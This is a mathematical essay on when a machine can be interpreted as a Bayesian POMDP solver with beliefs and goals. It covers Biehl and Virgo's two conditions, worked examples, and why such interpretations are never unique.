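# Whether a machine has a unique interpretation as a POMDP solver, and what ambiguity means for ascribing beliefs and goals

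## What it means to interpret a machine as solving a POMDP

People often ascribe beliefs and goals to things that are not people. An engineer may say that a navigation system thinks the car is on a side road, and a biologist may say that a bacterium is looking for food. One line of research in the theory of agency aims to specify exactly when such descriptions fit. It considers whether an observer can interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a hidden world and its outputs as the best actions for some goal, where a machine is anything with inputs, internal states and outputs. The hidden world and the goal come from a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard kind of decision problem. If exactly one such interpretation fitted each machine, the machine's workings would determine its beliefs and goals. If several fit, its beliefs and goals either depend on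 something else as well or are indeterminate.

Suppose a box has a heads counter, a tails counter and a small display. Somebody flips a coin repeatedly and presses a key to record each result. The box adds one to the matching counter and then displays a bet on the next flip. It bets on heads if the heads count is at least as high as the tails count, and on tails otherwise. This describes the box completely, but an onlooker may still want to add that it has been learning about the coin, now thinks the coin favours heads, and is trying to bet correctly. No part of the circuitry is labelled "belief" or "goal", so it is not obvious what would make the onlooker right or wrong.

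In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) formally defined what it means to interpret a machine as having beliefs. For example, they interpret a machine that counts two kinds of observation as inferring the bias of a coin. Biehl and Virgo (2022) extended this account to actions and goals in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*.

### Machines and decision problems

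Biehl and Virgo work with stochastic Moore machines, called "machines" from here on. A machine has sets of internal states, inputs and outputs, and two rules. The update rule, μ, takes the current state m and an input i and gives a probability μ(m′ | i, m) for each possible next state m′. If the machine is deterministic, as the box is, one next state has probability one. The output rule, ω, assigns a single output ω(m) to each state. At every step the machine shows the output of its current state, receives an input and moves to a new state. A state of the box is a pair of counts, the inputs are flips and the outputs are bets. Much more general classes exist, but this one includes the digital computers that control most artificial agents.

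A POMDP is a problem for a decision maker who cannot see the whole situation. Karl Johan Åström described the model in 1965 and operations researchers introduced the acronym in the 1970s, according to *Pomdp*, an article on software for solving such problems. A POMDP has these parts:

- a set of hidden states, one of which is the true state of the world at each moment;
- a set of actions;
- a set of observations;
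- a model, κ, where κ(h′, i | h, a) is the probability that a world in hidden state h, after action a, moves to hidden state h′ and produces observation i;
- a reward, r(h, a), a number that depends on the hidden state and the action.

For the box, suppose that the person with the coin drew it from a bag of two and keeps it throughout. One coin lands heads with probability 3/4, and the other with probability 1/4. The hidden state is which coin the person drew, the actions are the two bets, and the observations are the flips. A correct bet earns one unit, so the expected reward is 3/4 for a bet on the side the coin favours and 1/4 for a bet on the other side.

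The goal in a POMDP is to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards. Discounting multiplies the reward at each later step by a further factor γ between 0 and 1, so the sum is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite and determines how large a later gain must be to justify a present sacrifice.

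### Beliefs, Bayes' rule and the optimal policy

A decision maker who cannot see the hidden state can still hold a belief about it, meaning a probability distribution b that gives each hidden state h a probability b(h). Bayes' rule says how the belief must change after an action a and an observation i. The new probability of hidden state h′ is

b′(h′) = Σₕ κ(h′, i | h, a) b(h) / P(i | b, a).

The numerator is the probability, under the old belief, that the world moves to h′ and produces observation i. The denominator, P(i | b, a), is the total probability of seeing i, obtained by summing the numerator over all h′. The result is the posterior, and the belief before the observation is the prior.

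In the coin problem, the prior might be 1/2 for each coin. The probability that the coin is the heads-favouring one and lands heads is then 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and the probability that it is the other coin and lands heads is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. After one head, the posterior for the heads-favouring coin is therefore 3/8 divided by (3/8 + 1/8), or 3/4. A second head raises it to 9/10, and a tail after that brings it back to 3/4. Each head multiplies the odds of the heads-favouring coin by three and each tail divides them by three, so the belief depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails.

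The belief carries everything in the past that matters for the next choice. Hansen, in *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs*, states this as a well-known result: the vector of state probabilities is a sufficient statistic for the history of a POMDP. An optimal policy can thus take the form of a function π from beliefs to actions. To find it, one solves an equation for V(b), the best discounted total that a decision maker with belief b can expect:

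V(b) = maxₐ ( Σₕ b(h) r(h, a) + γ Σᵢ P(i | b, a) V(b′) ),

where b′ is the Bayesian update of b for action a and observation i. The first term is the immediate reward and the second is the value of wherever the next belief lands. The optimal policy π picks an action that attains the maximum. Such an action may pay badly at once and still be right, because it brings useful information or moves the world into a better state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, describe optimal choice as a balance among information, reward and the effect on the world. The coin problem is simple because a bet neither changes the coin nor reveals anything about it. The best bet is the side that the belief makes more likely.

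### The two conditions

To interpret a machine as solving a POMDP, an observer treats the machine's inputs as observations and its outputs as actions. The observer also supplies an interpretation map, ψ, which assigns a belief ψ(m) to each machine state m. This map must satisfy the two conditions in Biehl and Virgo's Definition 5.

The belief condition concerns every transition that can happen. Whenever μ(m′ | i, m) is above zero, the belief assigned to the new state m′ must be the Bayesian posterior of the belief assigned to the old state m, given the input i and the action ω(m):

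ψ(m′)(h′) = Σₕ κ(h′, i | h, ω(m)) ψ(m)(h) / P(i | ψ(m), ω(m)).

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same idea as a requirement that two procedures give the same belief. The first is to let the machine move and then look up the belief of its new state. The second is to look up the belief of its old state and then apply Bayes' rule. If the machine moves at random, every state it can reach from m on input i must have the same posterior, regardless of how likely each move is.

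This condition doesn't constrain the machine's next belief after an input to which its current attributed belief gives probability zero, which Virgo, Biehl and McGregor call a subjectively impossible input. The formula would then divide by zero. Their consistency equation has the denominator multiplied across to the other side, so both sides are zero and the machine's next state may carry any belief. The box has no such inputs under the reading above, since either coin can land either way. If the bag had held a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin, one head would have made the belief certain, and a tail afterwards would have been subjectively impossible. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor mention two ways to close this gap, leaving some machine states without a belief or requiring a meaningful posterior even here, but they adopt neither.

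The action condition concerns the output. In every state, the output must be the action that the optimal policy prescribes for the belief assigned to that state:

ω(m) = π(ψ(m)).

A consistent interpretation of the machine consists of a hidden-state space, a model, an interpretation map and a reward that together meet both conditions. The box has one in which the interpretation map assigns to each pair of counts the belief that Bayes' rule yields from even odds. Five heads and three tails, for example, give a probability of 9/10 that the coin is the heads-favouring one. Another head moves the counters to six and three, which the map assigns 27/28, and updating 9/10 by Bayes' rule also gives 27/28. The box bets on heads in both states, as the policy requires. When the counts are level, the two bets are equally good, and π must choose heads.

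The interpretation map can assign the same belief to different states. For example, it assigns the same belief to a count of five heads and three tails as to a count of two heads and no tails. The box therefore stores more information than this interpretation uses.

States with different outputs must have different beliefs. If states m and n had the same belief, π(ψ(m)) and π(ψ(n)) would be the same action, so by the action condition m and n would have the same output. If an observer posits a hidden world with a single state, only one belief about it is possible, so the interpretation can fit only a machine whose output never changes. The argument depends on π being a fixed function that always breaks ties the same way for a given belief. If each output only had to be among the best actions, an observer could set every reward to zero, and any machine would count as a solver with any beliefs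 that met the belief condition.

A machine that meets these conditions is said to solve the POMDP because it works like the textbook solution, which, as Biehl and Virgo point out, is itself a machine. The textbook machine's states are the beliefs themselves, its update rule is Bayes' rule, and its output rule is the optimal policy. Biehl and Virgo's definition also covers machines whose states only encode beliefs, as a pair of counts does. They prove that the encoded beliefs update in the same way as the textbook ones for every input that is possible under the interpretation. Under the attributed model, a machine state m therefore has the value V(ψ(m)), and the machine's outputs achieve that value.

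### One step of Sondik's machine

Biehl and Virgo's own example begins with a problem from Sondik (1978), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*. Hansen explains the problem as one of marketing. A firm cannot see whether consumers prefer its brand, but it can see whether they buy, and in each period it markets either a luxury or a standard version of its product. Biehl and Virgo number the two hidden states, the two actions and the two observations, and give these figures:

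| Action | Hidden state | Chance of moving from this state to state 1 | Chance of input 1 on arriving in this state | Reward as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 3/5 | −4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 9/10 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2/5 | 2/5 | −3 |

The machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1. Its output is 1 when m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. A set of formulas determines how the state updates. For instance, when m is below 0.1188, input 1 changes m to 15/(6m + 20) − 1/2. This formula contains no reference to a consumer, a brand or a probability. The interpretation map gives m its meaning as the probability that the hidden state is 1.

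If the machine starts at m = 0 and receives input 1, the formula gives 15/20 − 1/2 = 0.25. If the interpretation is consistent, applying Bayes' rule to the table must also give 0.25.

1. At m = 0 the belief is certain that the hidden state is 2, and the machine's output is 1.
2. Under action 1, a world in state 2 moves to state 1 with probability 1/2 and stays in state 2 with probability 1/2.
3. The probability of arriving in state 1 and producing input 1 is 1/2 × 1/5 = 0.1. The probability of ending in state 2 and producing input 1 is 1/2 × 3/5 = 0.3.
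4. Input 1 therefore has a total probability of 0.4, and the posterior for state 1 is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

The two routes agree for this m and every other m in this range, because the same calculation for general m gives (5 − 3m)/(20 + 6m), which is the machine's formula rearranged. At 0.25 the output changes to 2, so the next update uses the lower half of the table. Another input of 1 takes the machine to about 0.624. An input of 2 would instead take it to about 0.110, which is below the switch point, so the output would return to 1.

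The action condition holds only if the signs are corrected by treating the table's figures as costs instead of rewards. At m = 0, the table gives −4 for action 1 and −3 for action 2. The machine outputs 1, but a decision maker maximising total reward would choose action 2. Sondik's paper is about minimising discounted costs, and costs of −4 and −3 are gains of 4 and 3, so action 1 is optimal at m = 0.

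The switch point of 0.1188 also needs adjusting, because it is correct for Hansen's version of the problem, which has different probabilities. For action 1 and hidden state 1, Hansen prints 0.8 and 0.2 where Biehl and Virgo print 0.2 and 0.8. With the probabilities in the table above, costs in place of rewards, and Hansen's discount factor of 0.9, solving the equation for V puts the switch at about 0.164. A machine that changed its output and its update formulas there would meet both conditions exactly. Biehl and Virgo use the example to prove that machines with such interpretations exist. The error doesn't affect that claim, because the textbook solution of any POMDP already supplies such a machine.

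### Consistent beliefs need not be correct

Neither condition refers to the machine's actual environment. The hidden states, the model and the reward are part of the interpretation, and they need only be mathematical objects. Whether an interpretation fits depends on the machine's update and output rules alone, so an observer could in principle check it with the machine disconnected from its environment.

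Suppose that no coin ever reaches the box, and that a bored person alternately presses the keys for heads and tails. Starting from equal counts, the attributed belief in the heads-favouring coin keeps alternating between 1/2 and 3/4. Each step correctly applies Bayes' rule to a false model, in which successive flips don't influence one another. The box always bets on heads and is right half the time, though anyone who noticed the pattern could be right every time. The interpretation is still consistent. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor designed their definition to allow this because a system that reasons well in one setting may be placed in another where the same inferences fail. Optimality is also relative to the attributed model, so an output that is optimal under the model may be a poor choice in the real environment.

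Biehl and Virgo's framework allows the model to differ from the actual environment and treats a match between them as a special case. They note that the original literature on the free energy principle, a theory in which the internal states of a physical system encode beliefs about its surroundings, derives the model from the dynamics of the actual environment, so the model cannot differ from it. Their framework is narrower in another respect, since it requires exact Bayesian updating and excludes a machine that only approximates it.

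The reward never reaches the machine in any form, whereas the hidden state is at least assumed to have some connection with the inputs. The box receives nothing for its correct bets and keeps no score. The observer attributes a goal to the machine because its outputs are what a decision maker with that goal and the attributed beliefs would choose. Evidence for a goal is therefore always indirect and always depends on some assumption about belief.

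### Agents and the intentional stance

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor call a machine together with a chosen interpretation of its beliefs a "reasoner". A reasoner has no goal and does not act on its beliefs. Biehl and Virgo similarly define an agent as a machine together with a POMDP that it solves. The agent is therefore the box together with the two-coin problem, not the box alone. If the same box also solved another problem, which can happen, the box and that problem would be a different agent. Biehl and Virgo offer this as an example of what a definition of agency could look like. They do not claim that all agents are rational, or that all agents have beliefs and goals.

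The definition draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several stances we can take towards a system to predict its behaviour. When we take the physical stance, we work out what the system will do from its physical constitution and the laws that govern it. We can instead take the intentional stance, which means treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do whatever such an agent would do. In Biehl and Virgo's summary, Dennett proposes that we count a system as an agent if the intentional stance gives us better predictions than the physical stance.

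Their own test assumes that the observer already knows the machine's dynamics completely, which they admit is a strong assumption, and checks whether beliefs and goals can be ascribed to the machine without contradicting those dynamics. An interpretation can pass without helping anyone predict anything. Someone who knows how the box counts can predict every bet without thinking about coins of different bias, yet the box still passes. An interpretation can also be useful for prediction and fail. Treating a good chess player as someone who wants to win and can see most threats is an excellent guide to her next move, but she sometimes blunders, and a single suboptimal move makes it inconsistent to interpret her as an optimal player with those beliefs and that goal. The results of Dennett's test also depend on how much the observer knows and can compute, because the gain in prediction is smaller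 for someone who can already calculate the physics. Consistency does not depend on the observer, because the machine, the POMDP and the interpretation map determine whether the two conditions hold.

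## Which machines have an interpretation, and why none has exactly one

No machine has exactly one consistent interpretation. If a machine has an interpretation with reward r, it also has one with reward c·r + d, for any positive number c and any number d. The hidden states, the model and the interpretation map stay the same, so the belief condition still holds. The value of each belief changes from V(b) to c·V(b) + d/(1 − γ), because a constant d at every step adds up to d + γd + γ²d + …. The totals for the different actions in the equation for V all change in the same way, so their order stays the same and the old policy is still optimal. In the two-coin reading, the box still bets optimally if a correct bet earns ten units instead of one, or if every flip costs three units.

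The reward is part of the POMDP, so strictly speaking, each choice of c and d gives a different interpretation. A machine therefore has either no interpretations or infinitely many. This ambiguity is as harmless as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Renaming the hidden states is also harmless, as is adding a hidden state to which every attributed belief assigns probability zero. The important question is whether a machine that has an interpretation can have only one, ignoring such changes.

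### Deterministic machines and the self-copy interpretation

Every deterministic machine has an interpretation, which an observer can build from the machine's own parts. Write g(i, m) for the state that follows state m on input i, and let the imagined world be a duplicate of the machine:

- The hidden states are the machine's own states.
- The interpretation map assigns to m the belief that the hidden state is certainly m.
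- Under the model, each input i arrives with a fixed probability q(i), and the hidden state then moves from h to g(i, h). In symbols, κ(h′, i | h, a) is q(i) if h′ = g(i, h), and 0 otherwise.
- The reward r(h, a) is 1 if a = ω(h), and 0 otherwise.

This self-copy interpretation attributes to the machine the goal of outputting whatever it outputs. Biehl and Virgo don't discuss this case, but a reader can check it against their two conditions. The first four steps concern beliefs and the last two concern actions.

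1. The belief ψ(m) gives all its probability to m, so the sum in the numerator of Bayes' rule reduces to one term, κ(h′, i | m, ω(m)).
2. That term is q(i) when h′ = g(i, m), and 0 for every other h′.
3. Adding up over all h′ gives the total probability of the input, P(i | ψ(m), ω(m)) = q(i).
4. Dividing the numerator by q(i) gives a posterior of 1 for g(i, m) and 0 for everything else. This is ψ(g(i, m)), the belief assigned to the state that the machine actually enters.
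5. The action a has no effect in the model, so the future term in the equation for V is the same for every action. The best action is the one with the highest immediate reward.
6. Under the belief ψ(m), the action ω(m) earns 1 and every other action earns 0. Hence π(ψ(m)) = ω(m), with no tie to break.

Step 4 needs q(i) to be above zero. If q(i) is zero, the input is subjectively impossible and the definition requires nothing. If there are finitely many inputs, an observer can avoid this case by giving each one a positive probability.

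In the self-copy interpretation of the box, the hidden state is a pair of counts instead of a coin. At five heads and three tails, it interprets the box as certain that the hidden counts are five and three. The two-coin interpretation then gives the next flip a probability of 9/10 × 3/4 + 1/10 × 1/4 = 0.7 of landing heads, while the self-copy interpretation with even odds gives it 0.5, whatever the counts. No renaming or rescaling turns one interpretation into the other. Since q was also a free choice, any deterministic machine with at least two inputs has infinitely many interpretations that disagree about which input to expect, so its interpretation is not unique even when we ignore the harmless changes.

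### Machines that move at random

The self-copy interpretation doesn't work for a machine that moves at random. If input i can take state m to either n or n′, Bayes' rule gives a single posterior, but the self-copy map assigns different beliefs to n and n′. Another interpretation may still fit. For example, a machine that moves at random among states with the same output always has an interpretation with a single hidden state.

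Virgo and colleagues prove a more general limit. If a machine has finitely many states and inputs, and every input can take it from any state to any state, then all its states must carry the same belief. Whatever state the machine starts in, the belief assigned to that state must give some input a positive probability, because the probabilities of the inputs sum to one. On that input the machine can move to any of its states, so they must all carry the same posterior, the one given by Bayes' rule.

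Their result is only about beliefs, and a machine of this kind still has a trivial interpretation as a reasoner whose belief never changes. The same proof works when the model includes actions, because the state m determines the action, but the consequence is stronger. States with the same belief must have the same output, so a machine of this kind with two different outputs has no POMDP interpretation at all.

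Suppose a switch has two states, on and off, and an input that commands each. A perfect switch is deterministic and has the self-copy interpretation. A switch that goes to the commanded state with probability 0.999, and otherwise to the wrong one, has no interpretation, because either state can follow either state on either command. Making the fault rarer doesn't help, because consistency depends only on which transitions are possible. This follows from requiring exact Bayesian updating, and Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate updating.

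### Inputs that the belief rules out

Some random machines do have informative interpretations. Virgo and colleagues give an example with three states, y₀, y₁ and y₂, and two inputs, s₁ and s₂. From y₀, s₁ leads to y₁ and s₂ leads to y₂. The machine stays in y₁ if it receives s₁, and in y₂ if it receives s₂. If it receives s₂ in y₁, or s₁ in y₂, its next state is random.

In their interpretation, the hidden state is either h₁ or h₂ and never changes. The world always produces s₁ in h₁ and s₂ in h₂. The machine is undecided between the two hidden states in y₀, certain of h₁ in y₁ and certain of h₂ in y₂. This matches the earlier case of the two-headed and two-tailed coins, where one flip reveals which coin it is. The random moves follow only inputs that are impossible under the attributed belief, so the definition doesn't constrain those moves. Virgo and colleagues compare this to logic, where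 any proposition follows from a contradiction.

The same exemption allows much less natural interpretations. Suppose a lamp can be red, amber or green. An input called "tick" moves it to the next colour in a fixed order, and an input called "shake" leaves it on a random colour. An observer can interpret the lamp as certain, in every state, that the next input will be a tick. The hidden world is again a copy of the lamp, and the goal is to show the matching colour. Ticks produce the right posteriors, and the exemption covers shakes because they are subjectively impossible. The interpretation would remain consistent even if someone shook the lamp a thousand times in a row, although after each shake it would attribute to the lamp complete certainty that a tick was coming next.

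### An exact test

The lamp suggests a test for whether any machine has an interpretation. Biehl and Virgo don't state one, but it follows from their definition. A machine has a consistent interpretation exactly when an observer can sort its states into groups that meet two requirements:

- All the states in a group have the same output.
- For each group, at least one input is certain to take all of the group's states into a single group, which may be the same one.

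Every machine with an interpretation passes, because its states can be grouped by the beliefs that the interpretation assigns to them. States with the same belief have the same output. Each belief gives some input a positive probability, and on that input Bayes' rule gives a single posterior, so all the states in the group move into the group with that posterior.

Every machine that passes has an interpretation, which we can construct by taking the hidden state to be the group and assigning each machine state certainty about its own group. For each group, we choose one suitable input and have the model make it certain. The reward is 1 for the group's output and 0 for any other, as in the self-copy interpretation. All other inputs are subjectively impossible, so we don't need to check them.

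The lamp passes because a tick has only one possible result in each of its states. The faulty switch fails because its two outputs require two groups of states, and either command could lead to either group.

Virgo and colleagues suggest two more repairs for subjectively impossible inputs, besides the two mentioned earlier. They regard all four as subtly different kinds of interpretation.

- The definition could allow the posterior to be undefined, so that some machine states have no belief. This makes the definition more permissive, and the lamp's interpretation survives.
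- The definition could require the posterior to be undefined. This excludes the lamp's interpretation, because a shake can leave the lamp on green, and green already has a belief.
- A further equation could force the posterior to make sense even after such an input. Virgo and colleagues don't supply the equation, but they suspect a connection with improper priors, which are prior weights that don't add up to a finite total.
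- The definition could require every input to have a positive probability in every state, so that the problem never arises.

For a machine with finitely many inputs, ruling out subjectively impossible inputs changes "at least one input" in the test to "every input". If a machine passes this stricter test, its starting state and inputs determine the sequence of groups, and so the sequence of outputs. Conversely, if the outputs from each starting state depend only on the inputs, the observer can group together states that would respond identically to every sequence of inputs, and these groups pass the test. The machines with an interpretation are therefore exactly those whose outward behaviour is deterministic from every starting state, even if their internal transitions are random.

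### Interpreting behaviour alone

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, take a related approach that ignores internal states and considers only a system's behaviour, meaning the probability of each output after any history of inputs and outputs. The observer imagines a teleo-environment, which receives the system's outputs and sends it inputs. At each step the teleo-environment may also signal success, but the system doesn't receive this signal. The attributed goal is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once, with no summing or discounting of rewards. The teleo-environment represents both the system's beliefs and its goal, and an observer may attribute it to the system if no other behaviour has a higher probability of success.

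Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to update correctly. McGregor, timorl and Virgo instead prove that a correct update is always available. If a teleo-environment fits the system now, an updated version will fit it after the next step. The update accounts for the latest input and output and assumes that success has not yet occurred.

McGregor and colleagues explain this assumption with an example in which a system's goal is to succeed at least once. With probability 0.9, the system succeeds at the first step and enters environment X, where output A would bring a second success. With probability 0.1, it fails and enters environment Y, where only output B brings success. The system can't tell X from Y. Ordinary Bayesian updating makes X far more likely, which favours A. But in X the system has already achieved its goal. Output A gives a 0.9 chance of achieving the goal and output B makes it certain,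 so the system should act as if it were in Y.

In this framework every system has at least one interpretation, though it may be trivial. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) defines a "doom" environment in which success never occurs. Every behaviour there has zero probability of success, so every behaviour is optimal.

A teleo-environment specifies a behaviour if that behaviour is the only optimal one, which is a stricter condition than being optimal. McGregor and colleagues prove that some teleo-environment specifies a behaviour if and only if the behaviour is deterministic.

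A random behaviour can't be the only optimal one because its probability of success is an average. If a system outputs red with probability p and green otherwise, its probability of success is p times the probability if it always chose red at that point, plus (1 − p) times the probability if it always chose green. One of these fixed choices must do at least as well as the mixture.

For a deterministic behaviour, an observer can construct an environment in which only that behaviour is optimal. Every input is equally likely at each step, and the system succeeds with probability 1/2 at each step as long as it has produced exactly the prescribed outputs. After the first deviation, success becomes impossible. A system that always produces the prescribed outputs will eventually succeed with probability 1. A system that might deviate could do so before it has succeeded, so its probability of success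 is below 1. Every input must remain possible, because otherwise two behaviours that differed only after an input that never arrives would do equally well.

McGregor and colleagues call the theorem a no-go result of a sort. The behaviours that a goal can specify have nothing in common except determinism, so agents can't be recognised by any other feature of their behaviour. But the theorem compares each behaviour with all others, and the result can change if the comparison is limited to systems without memory. Suppose that a driver must go straight on at one junction and turn off at the next, but can't tell the junctions apart or remember passing one. A fixed choice always fails. Going straight on with probability p at each junction succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, so here a random behaviour is the only optimal one. This is a simplified version of the "absent-minded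 driver" problem, which McGregor and colleagues use to make the same point.

### Why the definitions disagree about random machines

A second lamp turns red or green at random at every step and ignores its inputs. It has no POMDP interpretation, but the doom environment fits it, as does any other teleo-environment in which both colours are equally good. The two definitions disagree because they treat ties differently. In Biehl and Virgo's definition, the random move gives the lamp no new information about the hidden state, so red and green must carry the same belief, and π allows only one output for each belief. McGregor and colleagues have no such rule, and if red and green do equally well, any random mixture of them is also optimal. If Biehl and Virgo also accepted any optimal action, the second lamp would have an interpretation, but, as noted earlier, so would every other machine.

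Specification is stricter than Biehl and Virgo's definition because it allows no ties between behaviours. It therefore excludes the lamp with ticks and shakes, which does have a POMDP interpretation. That interpretation depends on shakes being subjectively impossible, whereas McGregor and colleagues prove that a specifying environment must keep every input possible while the system behaves optimally. If the POMDP definition also required every input to be possible, the two approaches would agree on all the cases below.

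| Machine | POMDP interpretation | POMDP interpretation with every input possible | Some teleo-environment fits | Some teleo-environment specifies the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The box that bets on coin flips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A machine that moves at random but never changes its output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The lamp with ticks and shakes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The switch that sometimes disobeys | No | No | Yes | No |
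| The lamp that is red or green at random | No | No | Yes | No |

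## How far the attributed beliefs can differ

The self-copy and two-coin interpretations of the box differ on which flip to expect next. More examples show how large such differences can be. To compare beliefs alone, we ignore the reward for now and require only the belief condition.

We can compare interpretations by the probability each assigns to the next input, P(i | ψ(m), a), which doesn't depend on how the hidden states are named. If two interpretations give different probabilities in the same machine state, renaming the hidden states can't make them equivalent.

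### New names and idle facts

Renaming the hidden states can change what a machine's beliefs appear to be about, because the machine's dynamics constrain how those states behave but not what they are. For example, the two-coin interpretation of the box works equally well if the hidden state is which of two diseases a patient has and each key press records a test result.

The choice of names for the hidden states can still seem important. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) study the control theory principle that a controller that can counteract disturbances must contain a model of the environment that produces them. Under the principle's assumptions, the controller has one interpretation in which its beliefs are about the environment, and another in which they are about the whole system, which also includes the controller itself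 and the plant it has to keep in certain target states. One of those assumptions, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to motivate, is that each state of the environment eventually goes with exactly one state of the whole system. Given this assumption, the two interpretations differ only in the names of the hidden states, although the second credits the controller with beliefs about itself.

An observer can also add an idle fact, meaning a hidden fact that never affects the inputs or the reward. Suppose the box's hidden world includes a distant planet that either has life or doesn't. The hidden state is now a pair (h, f), where h is the coin and f is the fact about the planet. The observer picks any probability distribution q over f and assigns each pair the probability ψ(m)(h) · q(f). Because the flips don't depend on f, Bayes' rule updates the belief about h as before and leaves q(f)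 unchanged, so the belief condition still holds. The outputs also remain optimal, because the reward doesn't depend on the planet. The observer can therefore interpret the box as 1% or 99% confident that the planet has life.

Such an opinion can change over time. The box's two counters together record the number of flips, n. An observer could add to the model an atom that has an even chance of decaying at each flip, and attribute to the box the belief that the atom is still intact with probability 1/2ⁿ. The observer could also link the idle fact to the coin. If the model includes the assumption that the heads-favouring coin came from Lisbon and the other one didn't, then at five heads and three tails the box is 9/10 confident that the coin came from Lisbon. Every further flip changes that opinion, although the coin's origin has no effect on how it lands.

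Reinforcement learning researchers remove irrelevant facts with bisimulation, which groups states that are equivalent in their rewards and future behaviour. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) explains that states differing only in irrelevant features fall into the same group, and that the coarsest such grouping keeps everything needed for optimal control. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) adapts a version of bisimulation for beliefs, originally limited to a single process, to compare different processes. An observer could apply such a test to two interpretations before concluding that they really disagree.

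Baltieri and colleagues' own construction represents a belief as a set of possible states, and attributes to each controller state the set of all outside states compatible with it. If part of the outside world runs independently of everything else, the set includes every state of that part, so the construction attributes no arbitrary opinions about it. Probabilities offer no equally neutral choice, because giving even odds to life on the planet is also an opinion.

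### Strength of belief

Two interpretations can agree about the hypotheses and still disagree about how confident the machine is. Virgo and colleagues describe a difference machine, which has no outputs and whose state is an integer k. Its two inputs are plus, which adds one to k, and minus, which subtracts one. If k starts at zero, it equals the number of pluses minus the number of minuses. Virgo and colleagues interpret the machine as working out which of two coins is producing its inputs, where one coin gives a plus with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25.

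To check whether the machine's dynamics require these two numbers, let the first coin give a plus with probability p and the second with probability q, both strictly between 0 and 1. Let O(k) be the odds of the first coin against the second in state k, and suppose neither coin has been ruled out.

1. After a plus, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by p/q, so O(k + 1) = O(k) · p/q.
2. After a minus, it multiplies them by (1 − p)/(1 − q).
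3. A plus followed by a minus brings the machine back to the state k, which carries only one belief. The two factors must therefore cancel, which requires p(1 − p) = q(1 − q).
4. This equation has two solutions. One is q = p, which makes the coins identical, and the other is q = 1 − p.

If the coins differ at all, they must be mirror images of each other. A third kind of coin can't be added, because its bias would also need the same value of p(1 − p), and only p and 1 − p have it. The odds are then

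O(k) = c · (p/(1 − p))ᵏ,

where c is the odds at k = 0. The dynamics place no further restriction on p or c.

With p = 0.75 and c = 1, the probability of the plus-favouring coin is 1/(1 + 3⁻ᵏ). Virgo and colleagues print a different formula, which seems to contain two slips. Its probabilities for the two coins add up to one half, and its probability for the plus-favouring coin falls as pluses accumulate. Neither slip affects their claim that a consistent interpretation exists.

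The next table compares three values of p when k = 3 and c = 1.

| Bias p of the plus-favouring coin | Factor by which each plus multiplies the odds | Attributed confidence in that coin | Attributed probability that the next input is a plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 77% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 96% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 99.9% | 90% |

An observer can even set p to 1, so that one coin always gives a plus and the other always gives a minus. The machine is then undecided at k = 0, certain of the first coin whenever k is positive, and certain of the second whenever k is negative. A minus at k = 3 is subjectively impossible, so the machine's response to it doesn't violate the definition. The same state can therefore represent a weak suspicion or complete certainty, depending on the observer's choice of p.

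Changing c moves the point at which the machine counts as undecided. With p = 0.75 and c = 1/27, the odds are even at k = 3, and at k = 0 the machine is fairly sure that the coin is the minus-favouring one. An observer can therefore attribute any degree of confidence to any one state. But choosing the confidence at two different states fixes both p and c, and therefore the confidence at every other state. A plus and a minus cancel out in all of these interpretations.

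Outputs don't necessarily determine which beliefs to attribute. Suppose the difference machine also bets, choosing plus when k is zero or more and minus otherwise, and a correct bet earns one unit. The bets are optimal if c lies between 1 and p/(1 − p). That narrows the range of c, but p can still be anything above 1/2, so we can't tell a cautious learner from a rash one.

### A different kind of hypothesis

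Virgo and colleagues also describe a machine that stores the number of pluses, i, and the number of minuses, j, with both counts starting at 1. In their main interpretation of this two-count machine, the coin may have any bias h between 0 and 1. The belief assigned to the state (i, j) is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

hⁱ⁻¹(1 − h)ʲ⁻¹.

At (1, 1) the density is flat, so every bias is equally likely. After a plus, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by h, which raises the first exponent by one. The result is the density for (i + 1, j), the machine's next state. A minus works the same way with the second exponent. Statisticians call a family of distributions with this property a conjugate prior, which is useful because updating a belief only requires updating a few numbers. Under this interpretation, the probability that the next input is a plus is i/(i + j).

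The difference machine can't have this interpretation. The counts (1, 1) and (100, 100) have the same difference, but the first goes with a flat density and the second with a density concentrated near 1/2. The two-count machine, however, can have any interpretation that fits the difference machine. An observer can transfer one as follows:

1. Subtract the counts to get k = i − j.
2. Assign to (i, j) the belief that the difference machine has in state k.
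3. Check that the two machines stay in step. A plus takes (i, j) to (i + 1, j), which raises k by one, and a minus lowers it by one, just as in the difference machine.

Since the beliefs of the difference machine follow Bayes' rule, the transferred beliefs do too. Virgo and colleagues say the interpretation has been "pulled back" from one machine to the other, and present the idea as a preview of future work. The two-coin interpretation of the box is an example, because it uses only the difference between the counters. Baltieri and colleagues define such maps more generally, allowing them to translate inputs as well as states. When the inputs stay the same, a machine that stores more information inherits the interpretations of every simpler machine it maps onto, so extra memory tends to increase the ambiguity.

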